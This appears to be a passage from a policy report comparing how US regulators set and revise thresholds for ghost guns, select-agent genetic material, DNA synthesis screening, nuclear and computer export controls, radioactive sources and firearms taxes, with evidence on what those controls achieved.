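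Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch supposed in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) that Congress singled out the frame or receiver because of its special role in building a gun. That part also carries the serial number, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Each gun therefore has one controlled part, which police can trace even if the owner has replaced everything else.

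In 1968 the government defined a gun's frame or receiver as the housing for the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. Some modern guns, including AR-15 rifles, divide these components between two housings, so neither fits the definition exactly. In 2022 ATF changed the definition to include parts that house only some of the key components.

### Parts kits and "readily converted"

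When Congress passed the act, few people could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home. 3D printing and reinforced polymers later allowed companies to sell kits of parts for customers to assemble. Some sellers argued that a kit was not a firearm, so they sold kits without serial numbers, records or background checks. Police submitted about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of that increase may reflect greater police attention to these guns. The government told the Court that its attempts to trace their owners had been "almost entirely futile".

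ATF's 2022 rule applied the Gun Control Act to kits that a buyer could readily turn into a working gun, and to partially complete frames and receivers. To decide what "readily" means, ATF considers how much time, expertise and equipment the work takes, how easy it is and whether the other necessary parts are available, but the rule sets no maximum time. The rule excludes raw material, such as an unmachined casting, that is not yet clearly identifiable as an unfinished part of a weapon.

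Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before ATF could enforce the rule. They argued that the act could not cover any kit or unfinished frame, however close to completion, and two lower courts agreed. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two.

Gorsuch's opinion used the example of a pistol kit that a buyer could finish in about 20 minutes with common tools. People often use a word such as "weapon" for an unfinished object if its purpose is clear, as they do with a disassembled rifle. The act also expressly includes starter guns, which fire blanks at races and need some work before they can fire a bullet. Gorsuch reasoned that if Congress considered a starter gun readily convertible, the same must be true of a kit that takes no more time, skill or special equipment. He also pointed out that ATF had regulated some unfinished frames and receivers for decades and that the plaintiffs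 had no "quarrel" with this.

The plaintiffs had claimed that the rule was unlawful in every case, so one clear example was enough to defeat their claim. The Supreme Court accepted that other kits might be too incomplete, or too hard to assemble, to count as weapons. It confirmed that an unfinished gun can cross the threshold but left the exact point to later cases.

The same court had rejected ATF's bump stock rule nine months earlier, but that case depended on the wording about a gun's trigger. Congress had expressly included readily convertible weapons in the definition of a firearm.

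### When genetic material counts as a select agent

A virus is little more than genetic material in a protein shell, so regulators who list viruses for control must also decide when the genetic material alone counts. The Code of Federal Regulations covers nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* limits this to material that a host cell could use to produce the virus with nothing else added.

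For toxins, DNA that is synthetic or recombinant (combined from pieces of different origins) counts if it codes for the toxic form and a cell or laboratory reaction could make the toxin from it. Nucleic acids that meet these tests fall under the same security and safety requirements as the virus or toxin itself.

Like the word "readily", these definitions depend on how much work remains, but the test for viruses is much narrower. A gun kit can count even if the buyer still has to finish and assemble it, whereas viral genetic material counts only if it needs nothing beyond a host cell to produce infectious virus. The select agent rules therefore exclude most fragments of viral DNA, including those that laboratories use in diagnostic tests.

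### The 85 per cent rule for smallpox

Congress tried a numerical approach for variola, the virus that causes smallpox, in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act makes unauthorised possession of the virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison. It defines variola as any virus that can cause smallpox in people, or "any derivative" of variola major, the deadlier of the virus's two forms, that contains more than 85 per cent of either form's gene sequence.

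The 85 per cent figure alarmed the health department because scientists did not agree on how to interpret measurements of similarity between related viruses. Variola's close relatives include cowpox and vaccinia, which laboratories use to develop and produce smallpox vaccine. By at least one method, some of these relatives might exceed 85 per cent, so a researcher working on a vaccine could have feared a life sentence.

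The department asked government lawyers for an opinion. The Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) avoided the question of how to measure 85 per cent by focusing on the word "derivative". It concluded that a derivative is something people have made from variola, so a related virus that occurs in nature does not qualify, however similar its genes. Congress had said it was targeting weapons with no legitimate private use, and vaccinia clearly had such a use. The five other government bodies that gave their views agreed.

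This protected vaccine research only because the lawyers found a limit elsewhere in the sentence. The 85 per cent figure still applies to viruses that people make from variola, and the definition gives no method for calculating it. In 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had recommended repealing the provision because it believed scientists could not meaningfully define an agent by sequence similarity alone.

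The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) considered whether genetic sequences could set a clearer boundary for the whole select agent list. One difficulty is that agents differ in how many genes make them dangerous. The anthrax bacterium and the smallpox virus each have many genes that contribute to disease, whereas the threat from the botulism bacterium comes largely from its toxin gene, which would count for very little in a percentage calculated across the whole genome. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone how dangerous an organism would be, but it thought sequences could help decide whether a piece of genetic material belongs to an agent already on the list.

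### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. Screening these orders means comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous agents and checking who the customer is. Screening can catch a worrying request before anyone holds material that the select agent rules would cover.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders began in the United States as a voluntary practice. The government published guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR) then required anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework.

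In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, directing agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The policy will take full effect in October 2027.

The policy applies to orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. Length is an easy way to decide which orders to examine, though it barely indicates how dangerous a sequence is. The examination depends on a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will maintain this list and the accompanying algorithm.

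Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish a list of suppliers that meet the requirements, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from an organisation that trains research staff. The main changes from the 2024 framework are:

| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
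|---|---|---|
| Proof that screening works | Mostly the supplier's own word | NIST verifies the screeners and tests suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
| Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a customer's laboratory | Covers their sale | Also requires the machine to refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |

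Similarity to a known sequence is a more suitable trigger for screening orders than for the 2004 smallpox law. A false match in screening may delay an order and lead to questions for the customer, whereas under the smallpox law it could lead to prosecution. Regulators can therefore set the screening threshold low enough to catch doubtful cases.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy's weakness is its scope. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But these penalties mean little to a company or individual without federal money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers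 may screen every order, while those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress.

Bipartisan bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier in the American market. American makers of synthetic DNA, which would have to comply, signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation is a think tank that helped organise the letter.

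### "Especially designed or prepared"

Nuclear suppliers faced the problem of controlling equipment decades before benchtop DNA synthesisers went on sale. A country that can enrich uranium itself does not need to import weapons-grade material, so limiting uranium exports is not enough.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers equipment as well as material. Its members may not supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to that material. Whether an item counts depends on the purpose it was made for. An ordinary pump is not covered even if an enrichment plant could use it, but a pump adapted for enrichment may be.

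This wording exempts most industrial trade, and a supplier cannot escape it by slightly changing a specification. But two similar items may be treated differently because of their design history, which an export official may find hard to establish. Lists of examples help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their export controls, has a "Trigger List" of items made specifically for nuclear use, so named because exporting them triggers safeguards.

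The group also has a separate list of dual-use goods, described in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025). Suppliers adopted the list in 1992, after inspectors discovered how heavily Iraq's secret weapons programme had relied on ordinary industrial goods. A test of purpose would not have covered these goods, because the same machine tool can make parts for cars or for an enrichment plant.

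For many dual-use items, the list instead sets a performance limit, such as the accuracy of a machine tool or the strength of a metal. An exporter can compare the limit with a data sheet without knowing why the manufacturer designed the product. But a fixed limit covers more ordinary products as industry improves, as happened with the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, and a buyer may still find uses for equipment just below it. Many governments therefore add a "catch-all" rule, which requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that it is for a weapons programme.

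Equipment controls also give authorities information about buyers. Grape and colleagues note that enrichment plants are easier to hide than reactors, but that buying equipment for an enrichment plant usually leaves a trail that export authorities or intelligence agencies can detect. A single order may reveal little, so officials need to consider a buyer's purchases together.

### The sum of fractions

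Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and engineers use them to inspect welds. The IAEA ranks these sources in five categories by how badly they could injure someone handling them without protection. American security rules concentrate on Categories 1 and 2, the most dangerous. These categories are separate from Categories I to III for uranium and plutonium, which concern material for nuclear explosives.

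The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) counts about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities in medical, commercial and research use in the United States. Its rules set separate activity limits for each of 16 radioactive materials. Activity is the number of atoms that decay each second.

Total activity would be a poor guide to a mixed collection, because the same activity can be much more dangerous in one material than in another. Regulators therefore divide the activity of each source by the limit for its material and add the results:

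*S = a₁/L₁ + a₂/L₂ + … + aₙ/Lₙ*

Here *a* is the activity of a source and *L* is the limit for that material. If *S* is 1 or more, the whole collection is over the threshold.

Suppose a laboratory has two sources. The first has an activity of 40 units, and the Category 2 limit for its material is 100. The second has 21 units, against a limit of 30. Each source is below its own limit, but the first is at 40 per cent of its limit and the second at 70 per cent, so the sum is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. Because the sum is more than 1, the laboratory must protect the two sources as a Category 2 quantity. They are still far below the Category 1 threshold. Its limits are 100 times higher, so the same calculation gives only 0.011.

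The method assumes that dangers add up in proportion to quantity. This is reasonable for radiation, since a person near two sources receives a dose from each. The formula quantity for nuclear material works the same way, since dividing it by 5,000 gives a sum of fractions.

The hard part of adding up holdings is deciding which ones to combine. American rules combine radioactive sources by place, counting them together if someone could reach them by breaching a single physical barrier. Toxins are usually added up by person, such as the principal investigator. Hafstad's cap on uranium applied to a whole country, and AI regulators face a similar choice when they count computing power across several training runs. The best unit depends on the threat. Adding up by place works for burglary, but it can miss a buyer who collects material from several suppliers. US government auditors have found weaknesses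 in how regulators added up separate purchases of radioactive material.

In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to relax the security duties for Category 1 and 2 sources, under the same executive order as its proposal on HALEU. The changes would leave the activity limits alone but reduce what is required of those who exceed them:

- Holders of Category 2 material would no longer have to verify every week that it was still there.
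- Refresher training and meetings with local police would take place at least every three years instead of every year, with extra sessions after certain changes.
- Staff with unescorted access would no longer undergo a new background investigation every ten years.
- Holders would no longer need a separate programme for testing and maintaining alarms.

The agency argued that other rules already required holders to detect and respond to theft. It also pointed out that many Category 2 sources, such as those for inspecting welds, are in daily use, so staff would quickly notice a loss. The second argument is weaker for sources in storage.

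The case for ending repeat investigations was that none had led an employer to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement took effect in March 2013. But with a ten-year interval, many employees would have had only one repeat investigation by 2026, and the record does not show whether the prospect of another check influenced anyone's behaviour.

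## How thresholds are revised as technology and knowledge change

Regulators can relax a regime without touching its thresholds, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to do for radioactive sources. Moving a threshold is a separate decision, and the law determines who may take it and what they must show first. Three American examples differ widely on both points, and in speed:

| | Select agent list | Firearms tax | Computer export limits, 1996 to 2002 |
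|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change it | Health and agriculture departments | Congress | The President, who had to justify the change to Congress |
| Evidence the law required | Assessment against criteria in the 2002 act | None | Foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security |
| Speed | Nearly five years for the latest removals | 91 years before Congress changed the main rate | Five increases in six years |

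### Scheduled review: the select agent list

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 requires HHS and the Department of Agriculture to review their parts of the select agent list every two years, republish them and revise them as necessary. In its final rule of December 2024, the Department of Agriculture notes that it began its review within two years of the end of the previous one (Federal Register, 2024). If the two years are counted this way, a review can last for years without breaking the schedule.

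The reviews have both removed agents from the list and added new ones. In 2012 officials removed agents including herpes B virus, which macaques carry, and the fungi that cause valley fever. In the same revision they added the SARS virus and two recently discovered haemorrhagic fever viruses, Lujo and Chapare.

Regulators can make urgent additions without waiting for a review. In November 2021, HHS listed the laboratory-made hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the SARS virus through an interim final rule, which took effect on the day of publication, and invited comments afterwards.

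Removal has been much slower. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which runs the agriculture department's part of the list, asked the public about possible removals in March 2020. APHIS (2024) published a proposed rule almost four years later, in January 2024, and took comments until 1 April. Both departments issued final rules that December. HHS had proposed other changes to its regulations in the same package but left those for a separate rule.

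Five agents came off the select agent list on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025). They were African horse sickness virus, a mildew that attacks maize, and three species of *Brucella*, which infect livestock and people. The process took four years and ten months, longer than two full review cycles.

Removals are contested because they give up some oversight to make research easier, and neither effect is easy to measure. APHIS argued that the select agent rules keep the public safe but limit research into countermeasures and treatments, so removing the five agents should allow more laboratories to study them safely. *Brucella* also circulates in animals, so guarding laboratory cultures does not stop people from getting it elsewhere. But it spreads easily through laboratory air and is a well-known cause of infections among staff. Once an agent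 is off the list, the program no longer requires background checks on people who handle it or reports of missing vials.

The Georgetown researchers found that no criteria for removal exist, so the two sides have no common test and their disputes are harder to settle. Officials also have a reason to be cautious, because the public would know whom to blame if someone misused an agent soon after its removal, but would not notice if restrictions had kept a vaccine from being developed.

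### A fixed sum: the firearms tax

Congress set the 1934 firearms tax at 200 dollars in the statute and did not index it to inflation. In *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas estimated that 200 dollars in 1934 was worth roughly 5,000 dollars in today's money. The court also quoted an earlier decision saying that Congress had explicitly intended to tax the weapons "out of existence".

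By 2025 the 200-dollar tax was worth about one twenty-fifth of its original value in real terms. Inflation weakened it almost every year without a vote in Congress, while the barrel limits changed only when Congress voted to change them. *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026), an article published by the gun-control group Everytown, reports that ATF's registry contained about 6.9 million silencers by October 2026. Some of those registrations date from after the tax ended, but the total still suggests that 200 dollars had long since stopped deterring buyers in the way Congress intended.

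When Congress did change the tax, budget procedure shaped the result more than any evidence about crime. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have removed silencers from the act, and in June a Senate committee's draft extended the removal to short-barrelled rifles and shotguns. The Senate was considering the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass budget measures but excludes provisions that have too little to do with taxes or spending. According to *Federal Judge Strikes Down NFA Registration for Suppressors and SBRs* (2026), from a website for gun owners, the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the deregulation had to come out, but the tax cut stayed in.

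Since 1 January 2026 the tax has been zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and the act's miscellaneous category of concealable guns. It is still $200 for machine guns and destructive devices. The statute still requires the untaxed weapons to be registered, although registration was originally meant to help the government collect the tax.

Opponents of registration sued on 4 July 2025, the day the President signed the bill. Courts had upheld the act since 1937 under Congress's power to tax. Judge Hendrix found that this basis had disappeared with the tax. He also refused to uphold the rules under Congress's power to regulate trade between states, because Congress had not invoked that power when it wrote them. He did not decide whether registration violates the Second Amendment.

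The President ordered the Justice Department not to appeal, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026). ATF later decided to stop enforcing registration, but buyers must still register in about 15 states whose own laws require the federal process, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026).

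In guidance that Lickenbrock quotes, ATF warns that enforcement could resume if Congress imposed a new tax, a court lifted Judge Hendrix's injunction or the Justice Department withdrew the policy. Unregistered weapons would then be contraband, and federal law generally provides no way to register them late. An owner who relies on the policy today could therefore face a felony charge if enforcement resumes. ATF still accepts voluntary registrations.

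Other lawsuits may still produce a broader ruling. Diaz reported in August that cases were continuing in Missouri and Kentucky, and that the Justice Department had defended the act in both. The Missouri plaintiffs also argue that Congress exceeded its powers when it cut the tax to zero but kept registration, according to a June order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri in *Brown v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (2026). *FPC Moves to End State-Level NFA Laws* (Knighton, 2026) reported that the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, has begun to challenge state versions of the law as well.

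### Repeated adjustment: computer exports

Inflation took decades to erode the real value of the firearms tax, but a limit on computer speed could be out of date within a year or two. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete. In 1993 President Clinton decided that the government should periodically reassess its computer export controls.

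Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study from Stanford University, proposed a method for choosing the limit. They looked for a range of performance within which a licence requirement could achieve something, and defined it by two bounds:

- **Lower bound:** the level below which control is no longer practicable. Manufacturers sell so many computers of this speed, through so many dealers, that no licensing office could keep track of them.
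- **Upper bound:** the performance that important security applications need, such as designing military aircraft or breaking codes.

A limit below the lower bound burdens exporters but stops almost no one from getting computers. If the limit is above the upper bound, foreign buyers can get the computers that the controls are meant to restrict without a licence.

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, set out the premises behind this reasoning. There must be important applications that a country could not run without such computers, or could run only in a severely degraded form. Some country of concern must have the scientific and military ability to pursue those applications. The computers must also have features that make effective control possible.

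According to GAO (1998), the 1995 study found that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) would be too expensive. It would also become increasingly ineffective, damage the credibility of export controls and place an unreasonable burden on the industry. The security applications fell into two groups, one at about 7,000 MTOPS and the other at 10,000 or more. A limit between those levels would have left the first group uncontrolled but still covered the second.

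Georgia Tech, where Goodman later worked, says *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy that Clinton announced in October 1995. The policy took effect in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers by how much they worried American officials. According to Johnson (2000), who testified to the Senate for the GAO, it raised the licensing threshold for most exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. The third tier contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The 7,000 MTOPS often quoted for 1996 is that tier's civilian limit.

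The limit for countries such as Russia and China then rose quickly:

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 (civilian buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (civilian buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| By the end of 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

This is a 27-fold increase in six years, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

Congress could not pass laws at that pace, so it let the President set the limit but required him to justify each change. Under the National Defense Authorization Act of 1998, each justification had to address whether other countries could supply computers between the old and new limits, all the military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect American security. Congress also imposed a waiting period, which delayed part of the August 2000 revision until the following fiscal year, according to the Commerce Department's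 *High Performance Computers* (2002).

The GAO found the justifications inadequate. GAO (1999) found that the President's 1999 report implied that foreign companies supplied more of these computers than the evidence showed. The government's study had found that American companies and their international partners overwhelmingly dominated the market for most of them. The GAO could not assess the new limits because the administration had justified them with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without clearly defining either. GAO (2002) reported that the justification for the limit of 190,000 focused on availability and again did not fully address what the law required.

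The administration was updating only the lower bound of the 1995 method. Evidence about availability alone can show that a limit has become impracticable, but to decide how far to raise it, officials also needed to know which military applications required more than 85,000 MTOPS and which required more than 190,000. The market evidence also supported the increases less than the administration implied. If nearly all the fastest machines came from American companies and their partners, the United States and its allies may have been able to control more of them than they tried to.

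Raising the threshold also did not address clusters of ordinary machines, and in 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. This measure multiplies the peak speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3, so a computer built from ordinary chips needs three times the raw speed of a vector machine to reach the same score. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, were typical of traditional supercomputers. The new measure focused controls on specialised hardware, which was harder to obtain elsewhere.

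### When the two bounds cross

The lower bound rises as ordinary computers become faster. The upper bound may hardly move, because a given simulation needs roughly the same amount of calculation each year, and the bound can fall when programmers find more efficient methods. The two bounds can eventually cross, and any limit is then either too low to enforce or too high to protect the application in question.

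Applications need different amounts of computing power, so a government can stop trying to control those that ordinary computers can already run and set the limit to restrict the computers needed for the rest. The 1995 figures implied such a choice, since a limit above 7,000 MTOPS left applications at that level uncontrolled. Officials can keep raising the limit in this way as long as an important application is still beyond ordinary computers.

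When none remains, the premise that the computers can be controlled no longer holds, and a licence based on speed has lost its purpose. The government could then base the licence on something else, such as the type of processor or the identity of the buyer, or control another thing the application needs, such as specialised software. If none of these is practical, it should end the licence requirement. Otherwise exporters would keep paying for a control that protects nobody, and officials might assume that it still worked.

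It is hard to tell when the bounds have crossed. Manufacturers know the market in detail and profit from higher limits. Those who know how much computing power a weapons program requires work for the military or its laboratories, and much of what they know is secret. A public review is therefore likely to hear more about the rise of the lower bound than about the upper one. An independent reviewer with access to classified evidence could correct this, much as Kemp and colleagues wanted for the study of HALEU.

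### Stable rules and accurate ones

Revising a threshold often can keep it closer to the actual danger, but people have to keep learning the new rule and may waste money preparing for the old one. A laboratory may spend years building secure rooms for an agent that officials later remove from the list. If a limit stays the same for decades, people can plan around it and governments can negotiate treaties that rely on it. This is part of the case for keeping the 20 per cent enrichment threshold for uranium unchanged in the dispute over HALEU.

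The two kinds of error also differ in how easily a government can correct them. HHS can put a bacterium back on the list and require laboratories to register their cultures again. An exported computer is much harder to recover. Silencers may also be hard to bring back under control. On the day ATF announced its new policy, the chief executive of Silencer Central said his company would soon begin shipping silencers to 30,000 dealers, according to Lickenbrock. By this reasoning, officials should have needed stronger evidence to loosen the computer limits than to remove an agent from the list. Instead, they raised the computer limits five times in six years, while removing five agents took almost six years.

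Indexing is a partial solution because a fixed formula updates the number. *Finding Common Ground* suggested it for computers in an appendix in 1991. It would have suited the firearms tax best, since linking the tax to consumer prices would have preserved its real value. An index based on the speed of computers on the market would have tracked the lower bound automatically, but it would not have accounted for the upper bound. There is no obvious index for pathogens.

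Legislators can also set the trigger themselves and let officials adjust the number, as the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do for training compute. This is faster than passing a new law each time, but the adjustments will be only as good as the evidence behind them. The 1998 act specified what the President had to analyse, and the GAO reported publicly that his analysis was incomplete, but the limit stayed at 190,000 MTOPS. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the Commerce Department adopted the same figure for its general control list in December 2003, so that slower machines needed a licence only for embargoed and sanctioned destinations.

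## What the thresholds achieved and what they cost

A licensing threshold costs money as soon as it takes effect, but its main benefit is preventing thefts, shootings or attacks, which is hard to measure. The evidence on the older regimes is therefore uneven. Researchers have studied American gun laws the most, because shootings are frequent enough to count. For pathogens there are some figures on costs and very few on benefits, and nuclear officials mostly report how much material they have removed.

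### Papers per research dollar

Dias and colleagues (2010) made the best-known attempt to measure what the select agent rules cost science. They counted research papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, and compared the counts with American research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules do not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their results, from which the last column follows:

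| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, which was not regulated. If costs for anthrax and Ebola would have risen by the same proportion without the rules, then the rules raised the cost per paper by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

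Even this smaller increase may have other causes. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive under any rules, and animal prices rose over the period. Funding for these two agents also grew sharply after the anthrax letters, and *Klebsiella* is a poor control for that growth. Morse worked at the CDC and had co-chaired the committee that designed the 1996 rules, so he had a stake in the question, but his objections are sound. The study shows that research on regulated agents became less productive per dollar, but not how much of the loss came from the regulations.

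The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, as did the number of institutions involved. New scientists entered the field, but many soon left. Dias and colleagues did not find this pattern among *Klebsiella* researchers. International collaboration declined for some anthrax research but grew for Ebola. The same rules covered both agents, so the rules alone cannot explain the decline.

Scientists are more negative about the paperwork than about regulation itself. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, more than 20 per cent of select agent researchers said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent agreed that these agents should be regulated.

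### Laboratories that gave up registration

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that when the CDC released its rule in late 2002, it expected the rule to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Far fewer registered. Morse counts just over 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012, with about 13,200 people approved for access. By the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people. A total of 105 institutions withdrew between 2015 and 2024.

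These figures do not show why the institutions left. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, and some laboratories would no longer have had to register after the list was shortened in 2012. The best source on institutions' reasons is a set of interviews by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*. They found that the cost of security was a major factor in many decisions to close select agent programmes. Institutions left after both the 2005 rules and the 2012 Tier 1 requirements. Maintaining the security equipment cost about as much as buying it. Checking one person's suitability for Tier 1 work could cost over $2,000.

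Universities could limit this expense by rearranging their laboratories so that fewer people had access. Public health and veterinary laboratories often could not, because their staff test for many diseases in the same rooms. Several gave up their Tier 1 status or their registration, although governments rely on these laboratories to recognise outbreaks. Research institutions cut back visiting scientist programmes, and some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay them through a long wait for clearance. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and did not try to estimate how common any of this was.

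Some of the losses may be permanent. KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011) describes a researcher who destroyed her cultures when she could not get the funding she needed. A government laboratory held duplicates, but she knew colleagues who had destroyed unique samples. Nobody recorded what share of American strains disappeared this way. Morse adds that poorly funded collections were vanishing before the rules existed.

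### American gun laws

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, spent ten years reviewing studies of American gun laws. The fifth and final scheduled edition of the review, which RAND (2026) announced in January, covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND rates the evidence for each effect, from weakest to strongest, as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive.

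RAND's review gives more support to licensing buyers than to banning particular designs. RAND has become more confident that permit-to-purchase laws, which require a permit before getting a gun, may reduce homicides. Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that this evidence is still rated only "limited". She reports the same rating for the evidence that permit laws and high-capacity magazine bans reduce the frequency or death toll of mass shootings.

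RAND found the evidence inconclusive on whether bans on assault weapons and magazines affect violent crime. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm used this finding against a proposed state ban in *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), but inconclusive evidence doesn't show that the bans have no effect. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) warned that policies with weak evidence "might well be quite effective" and blamed shortcomings in the research. The effects are hard to study because states pass few such laws, often several at once, and the outcomes of most interest are rare.

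Estimates of how gun laws affect mass shootings depend heavily on the method. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) compared state laws and found that permits looked promising for reducing the rate of mass public shootings, and magazine bans for reducing the number of victims. Assault weapon bans did not appear to affect the rate. According to UConn's *Renewing Assault Weapons Ban Could Have Prevented Mass Shootings*, another team modelled the national trend from 1966 to 2022 and estimated that the federal assault weapons ban prevented five public mass shootings in its ten years. The federal law also banned large magazines, and a national trend cannot separate the effects of the two measures, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Because the estimated effect is only five shootings, it is also sensitive to how researchers define a mass shooting and what trend they assume.

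### The federal ban of 1994

The most detailed evaluation of the federal law, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), examined how often criminals used the banned products, using data on guns that police had recovered or linked to crimes in six cities. The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17 to 72 per cent, depending on the city. Most of the decline was in assault pistols, with no clear decline in assault rifles.

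Banning assault weapons had little potential to reduce gun crime, because most studies had found that they were used in about 2 per cent of gun crimes before the ban. Guns with large magazines accounted for 14 to 26 per cent, so the ten-round limit on magazines could have mattered more. But in the four cities with data on magazines, criminal use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s, which offset the decline in criminal use of assault weapons.

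Koper and colleagues attribute this mainly to the exemption for products made before the ban. Americans already owned about 1.5 million assault weapons and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines. Dealers could also legally import magazines made before the ban, and another 4.7 million arrived between 1995 and 2000. A threshold that covers only new products can take decades to change what is in circulation if the existing products last that long. Announcing a ban in advance can also enlarge the exempt stock. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found limited evidence that sales and prices rise before such a ban takes effect.

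The team concluded that renewing the ban would probably have small effects, "perhaps too small for reliable measurement". The team could not tell how often an attack depends on firing more than ten shots without reloading. In one city, 3 per cent of handgun attacks with gunfire involved more than ten shots, and these attacks accounted for almost 5 per cent of the people hit. Congress let the law expire three months after the report, before the stock of old magazines had shrunk enough for researchers to measure what effect the limit could have.

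### Australia after 1996

After the Port Arthur shooting, Australian governments banned most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, and bought back about 650,000 guns. Simon Chapman and colleagues reported in *Injury Prevention* in 2006 that Australia had 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the decade after them. They also found that gun deaths fell faster after the reforms than before.

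Researchers disagree about how to compare gun deaths with earlier years, because deaths were already declining in Australia and they had to estimate where the old trend would have led. In a 2007 study, Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, who were both active in shooting organisations, extended the earlier trends. They found that gun suicides fell below the projection but gun homicides did not differ from it significantly. Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared states instead of relying on a single national trend. They reported in 2010 that gun suicides fell most where the buyback had collected the most guns per person, with no significant change in deaths by other means. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar in size but much less certain.

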